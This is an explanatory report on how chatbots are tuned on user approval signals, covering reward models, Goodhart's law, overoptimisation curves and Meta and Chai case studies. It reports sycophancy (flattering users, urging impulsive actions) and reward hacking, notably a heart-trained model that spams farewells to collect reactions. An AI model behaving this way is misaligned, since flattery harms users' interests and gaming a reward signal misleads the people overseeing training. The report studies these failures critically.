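# Optimising AI for user enthusiasm: reward proxies, engagement and escalating harm

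## How chatbots are trained on what people like

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude get their manner partly from training on what people like. The companies that run them collect signs that people like an answer, such as thumbs-up clicks, heart reactions and return visits, then adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. Social media companies use similar signs to rank their feeds. This training is a big reason modern chatbots are pleasant to talk to, but it doesn't necessarily make users' lives better, because people can like answers that harm them.

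Suppose a woman has spent two hours telling a chatbot about her business idea. It is one in the morning, the tone has grown more and more excited, and she now wants to resign from her job the next day. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, and she clicks the thumbs-up under the reply. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that click lets the company train its models on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out of training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on the whole conversation, which it keeps for up to five years and detaches from the user's ID before using.

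Her click shows that she liked the reply at that moment. It doesn't show whether the plan was sound or whether she would still approve a week later. Suppose many users behave as she did, and click more readily as a conversation becomes more intense, meaning more emotionally charged, frequent and absorbing. What would a system learn from their clicks?

### From raw text to a finished assistant

User clicks can change a chatbot's behaviour at several points late in its training. The first stage is pre-training, in which engineers run an enormous body of text through a language model and adjust its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model does little except continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When a strong base model receives the words "The president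 of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush's name, then drifts on to the governor of Florida, a deadline for online gambling rules and an international convention on plant varieties.

Fine-tuning on example answers turns a pretrained language model into one that replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained the model to predict those answers, token by token, for about 13,000 prompts. Today the examples may come from people or from existing models.

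Writing good answers is slow and judging them is much easier, so the next stage collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Engineers use these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much people would like that answer.

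The usual recipe goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ for the one the rater rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y_c$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

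$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then changes $\theta$ so as to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one and small when it scores the chosen answer much higher. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the chance is 88 per cent and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model strongly towards reversing the order.

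Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the loss. A high score therefore means that people would pick this answer over the alternatives, and no particular score marks an answer as good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in the data need not be correct, only better in the rater's eyes than the others shown. If both answers flatter the woman with the business plan, one of them is still recorded as the better answer.

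Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The chatbot generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Leaving aside an optional extra term, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

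Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigned to it before this stage. The second term penalises drift from that earlier model, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people like, and training a chatbot too hard to raise the reward model's score will produce answers that score well for bad reasons. This is an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law.

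The period this reward covers matters a great deal for the woman at one in the morning. In the InstructGPT set-up, each round of training ended after one prompt, one answer and one score. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same arrangement for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where training held the earlier conversation fixed and optimised only the final reply. What happens to a user afterwards doesn't affect the reward unless somebody builds it into the score.

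Chatbot training combines several reward signals, which are scores that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's own signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. For mathematics and programming, companies now also check automatically whether an answer is right, and this kind of training has taken a growing share of the computing budget. Automatic checks are less useful for tone. Lambert compares two replies to someone who panics about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick rehearsal and then rest. No automatic check can mark either reply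 wrong, so training for tone relies mostly on human preference.

The last step before a full release is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new model and compares how the two groups behave. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10 per cent of traffic and compared the results after a week. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A/B tests do not train the model, but a company that repeatedly keeps whichever version users click on more will move its product towards clicks, even if it never uses clicks in a reward model.

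### Whose approval, and in what form

The judgments in this process can come from paid raters, from the people who use the product, or from other AI models.

Paid raters follow written instructions, and those who worked on InstructGPT first had to pass a screening test. Raters usually read someone else's conversation, so they are calmer than the user and know less about what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

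AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the best-known version, a model reads two answers along with a written principle and picks the one that fits the principle better. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, while AI data is consistent but biased, so it tends to repeat the same mistakes.

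End users are the third source. Their reactions cost nothing to collect, whereas a small contract for paid comparisons costs about half a million dollars. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, but the service is large enough for that to provide sufficient training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also defends Meta's approach on principle, arguing that a rater who follows a rulebook is often a poor stand-in for the user, because real users have aims and circumstances that the rulebook's writers never thought of. This is a fair point, since someone who asks for blunt criticism of a poem knows better than a contractor does whether the criticism helped.

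The remaining reason is money. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a signal that is plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. For the last criterion they use retention, meaning whether users are still active in their second week. Users who stay pay subscriptions or see advertisements, so a signal chosen because it predicts retention also tracks revenue closely. How closely it tracks satisfaction depends on why people stay. Han and colleagues do not claim to measure satisfaction directly, and call their signals practical proxies for it. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a target, the thing the designer wants to bring about, when the target is hard to measure.

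User signals can be explicit, meaning feedback that a person deliberately gives on an answer, or implicit, meaning ordinary behaviour that the company chooses to treat as feedback. Both Meta teams considered a range of these signals.

| User signal | Form | What the company records | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Explicit | A click on one reply | Courtesy, amusement, relief |
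| Thumbs-down | Explicit | A click on one reply | A true answer the user did not want |
| Written comment | Explicit | Text about the reply | Annoyance with the app as a whole |
| Continuing | Implicit | Another message within ten minutes | A failed answer that forces a second try |
| Mood of the next message | Implicit | Whether it reads as positive | Good news from elsewhere |
| Returning | Implicit | A visit the next day | Habit, or an unfinished task |

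Turning such signals into a reward model takes a different loss, because a user normally sees one answer and there is no pair to compare. Engineers label each reply $s = 1$ if the signal occurred and $s = 0$ if it did not, and train the model to output a probability $p$ that it will occur, with the loss

$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

This penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. It also assigns a label to replies with no reaction, so in the heart-reaction data of Han and colleagues, a reply that the user valued but left unmarked gets the same label as one the user hated.

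### Liking, using, being satisfied and being well

This report distinguishes four terms that are often confused. *Enthusiasm* is expressed liking, such as thumbs-up clicks, hearts and warm replies. *Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product, whether or not they like it. *Satisfaction* is a user's judgment that the product did what they wanted, which a company might learn by asking the next day. *Wellbeing* is how well a person's life goes for them. Studies measure parts of it, such as mood or loneliness.

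The woman who wants to resign could receive any of four replies. The first calls her idea brilliant and says she was born to do this, and she is delighted and gives it a heart. The second asks an intriguing question about the business, then another after each answer, and she is still typing at three in the morning. The third drafts the courteous resignation letter she asked for, and the next morning she rates the service five out of five. The fourth suggests that she sleep, look at her savings and talk to her partner before she sends anything. She is deflated, closes the app without a click and stays away for a week, but half a year later she is better off for the advice. The first reply scores best on enthusiasm, the second on engagement, the third on satisfaction and the fourth on wellbeing. The cautious reply might instead have made her miss the chance to build a successful business, and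 no signal the company collected that night would have shown which outcome to expect.

Of the four, engagement has the most exact definition in practice. Nie and colleagues made it the stated goal of their work and divided it into breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week during which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. With daily periods, someone who was active on three days of seven contributes three sevenths. Depth is the average amount of activity among those who were active at all. Both formulas are meant to measure use, and neither has a term for whether the user enjoyed the visit, so a compulsive user and a contented one with the same number of visits look identical.

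The first of the four replies is an example of *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. Lambert defines it as flattering users or agreeing too readily with what they already believe. OpenAI, which withdrew a GPT-4o update within days in 2025 because of sycophancy, uses the term more widely, to include "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In this wider sense, a sycophantic reply can be gloomy or furious, as long as it goes along with the user's state of mind.

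Sycophancy is also a known risk of the data. Lambert, crediting John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, raises the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since people tend to favour answers that agree with them. A company can separate the two roles when it uses paid raters, but not when it relies on user signals, because users always judge the answers to their own prompts.

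A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. The gentler reply to the panicking speaker truthfully calls stress before a presentation normal and still recommends a rehearsal. A reply that told the same person they were a natural and needed no practice might also get a heart, and the click would not distinguish reassurance from flattery.

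## When a measure and its goal come apart under optimisation

A thumbs-up can still be a decent guide to good replies as long as most of the warm replies users see are honest. But it can become less reliable once someone optimises for it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. A central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply moves with inflation, then see the link weaken after it starts setting policy by that measure.

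The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in a 1997 paper on auditing British universities. "Target" here means the proxy, the number that people try to hit, and not the goal behind it. The popular form goes too far, since a measure can lose part of its value and still be worth using. It is also less exact than Goodhart's own wording, which describes the breakdown of a statistical link between two quantities. For a chatbot trained on user reactions, the link that matters is between approval and wellbeing (treated here as a single number, though philosophers disagree about what it consists of).

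### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms, which often operate together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the measure $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus random noise, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for high noise. Suppose approval equals wellbeing plus chance factors such as the user's mood that day. A company that keeps the replies with the most hearts will then keep some that got them by chance. If the chance factors vary as much as wellbeing does, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a reply two points above average on approval is on average one point above average on wellbeing. Selection still improves wellbeing, but only half as much as it improves approval. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,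 pointed out that if this kind of noise were the only problem, the true goal would keep rising whenever the proxy rose.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that follow a power law, under which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have thicker tails than the goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a lower value of the goal. If approval had errors like these, a few replies would set off huge enthusiasm for reasons unrelated to whether they help.

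In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a system outside the range where anyone has observed the link between the measure and the goal. In ordinary conversations, users prefer warm replies to curt ones, and the warmth may well do them good. A company that trains hard on this preference will get replies warmer than any in its data, such as one telling a tired woman at one in the morning that she was born to run this business. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, which is harder to get right. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal case into two types. In the first, the relationship is the same everywhere, but people have fitted too simple a curve to a narrow part of it. In the second, the relationship changes at a boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register.

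Causal Goodhart arises when somebody intervenes on the chain of causes that links the measure to the goal. A useful reply solves a problem, and the relieved user clicks the heart button. A chatbot can also produce relief directly, by telling a worried user that a changing mole is harmless. The user still clicks, but still needs to see a doctor about the mole. More crudely, the company can double the size of the heart button and collect more hearts for the same replies.

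Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Suppose a platform lets the public create chatbot characters and ranks the characters by hearts. Creators who want the top spot will write characters that beg for hearts or sulk when they don't get them. A trained model could in principle manipulate its reward model in a similar way. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to manipulate deliberately, and warned that their findings might not hold for models that could.

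### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example shows extremal Goodhart at work. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. Let $x$ be the intensity of a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 10. Approval rises in step with intensity, while wellbeing rises and then falls:

$$A = x, \qquad W = 4x - 0.5x^2$$

An emotionally flat exchange does little for the user, some emotional involvement helps, and involvement beyond $x = 4$ does harm. Every user has the same curve here, although real users would differ.

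Before launch, the company has data only on conversations between 0 and 4, where wellbeing rises from 0 to 8 as approval rises from 0 to 4. If the conversations are spread evenly, the correlation between the two is 0.97, so approval easily passes a check on whether it tracks wellbeing. The correlation over the whole scale would be −0.61, but nobody has data for the rest of the scale.

The company starts from a model at $x = 2$ and trains it to maximise approval minus a penalty for moving away from the start:

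$$A - \frac{k}{2}(x-2)^2$$

The number $k$ sets how strict the penalty is. The maximum is where the slope $1 - k(x-2)$ equals zero, so $x = 2 + 1/k$.

| Stage | Penalty $k$ | Intensity $x$ | Approval $A$ | Wellbeing $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Strict penalty | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Looser penalty | 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Loosest penalty | 0.125 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

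With the strict penalty, training on approval makes users like the model more and leaves them better off. At $k = 0.25$, intensity reaches 6 and wellbeing returns to its level before training. With a looser penalty than that, users would have been better off without the training, and at $x = 10$ they would have been better off with no conversation at all. Approval rises at every step, so the model at intensity 7 would beat the model at intensity 4 in an A/B test judged on approval.

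All of this depends on where the wellbeing curve peaks. Had it peaked at 12, every setting in the table would have helped users.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which harm follows from the situation itself, whatever method the optimiser uses. In their model a human has a robot change the world on the human's behalf. A state of the world has $L$ attributes, all of which the human cares about. The theorem rests on these premises:

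- The human's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one thing means less of another.
- The proxy covers only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and rises with each one it covers.
- The robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.
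- For every utility level $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical cause.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to matter.

Optimising the proxy therefore eventually takes the human's utility below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This happens because, while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can trade some of it for a little more of something the proxy counts, and the proxy measures only the gain. The compactness condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimise to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

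Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, full optimisation gives those two about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. The loss stops there because the budget counts squares, so negative values use up resources too, whereas an unlimited loss is possible only if attributes can keep falling.

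These premises hold to varying degrees for a chatbot trained on approval. The proxy is certainly incomplete, since clicks don't measure a user's sleep, savings or marriage. Time, at least, is also limited, because an hour with the chatbot at one in the morning is an hour without sleep. Within a single reply, though, training may be able to improve the reply a lot before it has to trade one quality for another. If an early model is both rude and wrong, training can correct both faults without making anything else worse. How far an omitted attribute can fall depends on the conversation, because someone who wants a spreadsheet formula has much less to lose than the woman about to resign.

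Of the theorem's premises, full optimisation against a fixed proxy most clearly fails. Companies stop training at some point, penalise drift and withdraw bad models, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility can keep improving if the human can replace the proxy at regular intervals, provided the proxy covers whatever matters most at the time, the robot wastes no resources, and the world changes slowly compared with the human's reactions. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. For chatbots, the theorem therefore describes the result of unchecked optimisation, but not how close any product has come to it.

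A proxy can also fail by giving even a small reward for a step on the way to the real goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the policy with the highest average reward under such a proxy stays at that step permanently. Feeling inspired about a business is a step towards running one, so a system rewarded for each inspiring evening might get the most reward by keeping the woman inspired and never helping her launch. This failure requires training that covers many conversations, so it is more of a risk when return visits are the reward than with the InstructGPT method, which scored one reply at a time.

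### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure how soon a real language model reaches the turning point. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of the humans. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

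They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the drift penalty switched off in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far the result had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ over the new model's answers. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score $R$ followed

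$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The fitted constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and the fitted constant $\beta$ reflects how quickly the improvement wears off. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strictness of a penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it is the wellbeing curve in the illustration. Under reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gains are gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

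Larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The study compared only two sizes of language model, and the larger one gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

The gold model in this experiment was trained on what raters preferred, so the curves show when a chatbot stops pleasing a simulated rater. They do not measure wellbeing. Gao and colleagues noted that overoptimisation can also come from a mismatch between people's labels and what they really want, which their set-up could not capture. That mismatch is the bigger worry when the proxy is user approval.

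Later researchers found the same rise and fall in other settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the general shape. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score against a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then fell to about 28, while the proxy rose to 72. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

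Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed best-of-$n$ and related methods and described four courses the true reward can take as optimisation pressure grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall (the hump), fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that is wrong but harmless, the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are still ranked correctly, so no amount of best-of-$n$ selection will make the results worse. Errors in a proxy do damage when they favour the same answers that optimisation selects.

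### Limits on drift, and what it takes to set them

Someone can accept all of this and still defend training on approval. A proxy can work well under light optimisation pressure, as it did with the strict penalty in the illustration, and companies limit drift for that reason. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites several earlier works that propose limiting optimisation power as a remedy for badly specified objectives.

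The drift penalty in InstructGPT's training shows how such a limit works. If training finds the exact maximum of the penalised reward, the new model is the old one with its probabilities reweighted:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the strictness of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before training and their reward scores differ by two points, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$. The factor is 55 at $\beta = 0.5$ and nearly 3,000 at $\beta = 0.25$.

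What this reweighting does to sycophancy depends on which answers score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact change. Let $g = 1$ if an answer endorses the user's false belief and $g = 0$ if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

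Training makes endorsement more common exactly when the starting model's endorsing answers tend to carry the larger weights. To see how often that happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimising harder for approval can therefore make a chatbot more truthful where raters reward truth.

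In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve its direction. The gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted, whatever the strength of the penalty, though they cautioned that other training settings might give a different result. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined when limiting KL divergence is enough. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. If extreme errors are common, a model can get a huge reward by slightly more often giving an answer that the proxy vastly overrates. It then hardly drifts, but is no better than the model it started from. The two reward models they tested mostly looked like the safer case, but they thought the errors probably weren't independent of quality.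 In the illustration, the gap between approval and wellbeing depends entirely on intensity, which training increases.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. If it grows more slowly the company forgoes improvement, and if it grows faster it risks overoptimising. The researchers tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. By the bare formula, those 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. They have yet to test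 it with human preferences, or by actually training a chatbot rather than selecting and reweighting its answers.

Having a billion clicks does not justify letting a model drift further, because $M$ counts labels, and more clicks only make the reward model better at predicting clicks. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback has the same limit, and its returns also diminish. Gao and colleagues estimate that the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

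Choosing the right limit takes some knowledge of where the proxy and the true reward diverge, which approval data can't provide. Khalaf and colleagues built an algorithm that finds the best stopping point for best-of-$n$, but it needs a sample of answers with their true rewards. They suggest getting these rewards from a stronger model acting as judge. That works for summaries, but for wellbeing, somebody would have to follow up with users weeks later to find out how they were doing.

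Even a little of that information would help. In the illustration, the first four steps up in intensity add 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points of wellbeing. A company that had measured wellbeing at each step, instead of only checking that it correlated with approval, would have seen the gains shrinking and could have guessed that the peak was near 4. That guess would be wrong if the relationship changed abruptly, for example if long conversations were harmless until the user started losing sleep. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard tests before launch as very insufficient because they miss effects that appear only once a system is in use. It is safer to increase the pressure in small steps and measure wellbeing after each one for long enough to detect harm. A one-week A/B test like Meta's would miss a harm that takes a month to appear, even if the company had asked users how they were.

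## What happened when companies trained on user reactions

Several companies have tuned chatbots on user reactions and published some of the results. They measured clicks, conversation lengths and return visits, often for many thousands of people. None reported checking whether users' lives went better, so the results show how this kind of training changes chatbots but give little direct evidence of how it affects users.

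*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to use user reactions at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers trained reward models to predict what users would do in the normal course of a chat. One predicted whether the user would send another message, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third predicted both together. The app then generated several candidate replies, usually four, and showed the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-$n$ sampling), leaving the chatbot itself unchanged.

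A thirty-day test on new users compared three reward models with using none. The model that predicted whether the user would send another message lengthened conversations the most, by 23.6 per cent, but raised the share of users still active on day 30 the least, by 12.1 per cent. The model that predicted whether a reply would be accepted lengthened conversations by only 3.6 per cent but raised retention by 24.7 per cent. Combining the two lengthened conversations by 16.8 per cent and raised retention by 30.3 per cent. In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70 per cent.

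### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues used reactions to change the chatbot itself. They worked on Meta AI, a general assistant whose users put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers collected a million examples and over-sampled those with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. They then trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a user would give a reply a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. When given one reply with a heart and one without, from conversations it had never processed, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time.

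The predicted score also forecast how users would react to whole models. Han and colleagues tested ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between each version's average predicted score and its change in hearts in live tests. They suggested using the score to stop releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

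Those separate checks matter because the classifier was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to handle the problem.

Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the heart prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward. The rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on the judgments of paid annotators, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

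| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are large relative to the baseline but very small in absolute terms. Out of a million replies, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 0.7 to 18.7 per cent for the moderate version and 18.7 to 37.4 per cent for the aggressive version. These intervals treat every prompt as independent. In practice a few users probably give hearts to many replies, so the true uncertainty is greater. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance, though the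 aggressive version's is much less likely to be.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because reward model scores have no natural zero, so the gap between two scores is more informative. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56 per cent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52 per cent. On that reading, both versions were modestly less helpful than the baseline.

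The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the baseline model wished them a wonderful rest of the day. A reply that scored higher for hearts wished them a blessed day full of joy, love and positivity, and told them to keep smiling. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given the most hearts before the training.

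The chatbot also kept saying goodbye. The aggressive version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and in one conversation it answered each of several gibberish messages with a new farewell. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot, and a reply that scored well for hearts was that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

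This is reward hacking. People tend to give a heart as they leave, once they have what they came for, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. Users' satisfaction caused both the heart and the farewell. In a clear case of causal Goodhart, training reproduced the farewell, which was much easier to produce than the satisfaction.

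Han and colleagues reported visible hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its farewells turn after turn. But the moderate version's rate of "bye" had already nearly tripled, so the habit started at the lower weight, before it was obvious to someone reading the conversations.

This hack earned the chatbot more hearts but ended conversations, because the chatbot said goodbye to people who had just said hello. A company seeking more engagement would hardly want that. User enthusiasm and engagement can therefore conflict, and training on approval does not always make a chatbot clingy. An early goodbye might even have helped the woman who was still planning her business at one in the morning. Han and colleagues warned that the hack could increase short-term approval at the expense of long-term engagement, but they did not report conversation lengths or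 return visits for the three versions, so it is unknown how far approval and engagement diverged.

They argued for using hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts. For thumbs-up clicks the figure was 5 per cent, and for thumbs-down clicks the odds were 7 per cent lower. But 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, and the aggressive version raised that rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the same relationship would imply an increase in the odds of about 0.02 per cent, too small for an ordinary A/B test to detect. The link more likely exists because people who already like the product give more hearts.

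As a fix, Han and colleagues proposed rewarding hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. A farewell would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not at the start. They left this for future work.

### Fifteen versions tuned for engagement

Another Meta team, Nie and colleagues, aimed directly at engagement in their work on the company's AI characters. They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and produced 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. They judged the later versions by breadth (how regularly people were active) and depth (how much active users did). For each measure, they reported the lift, which is the percentage by which the average for the new model's users exceeded the average for the old model's users.

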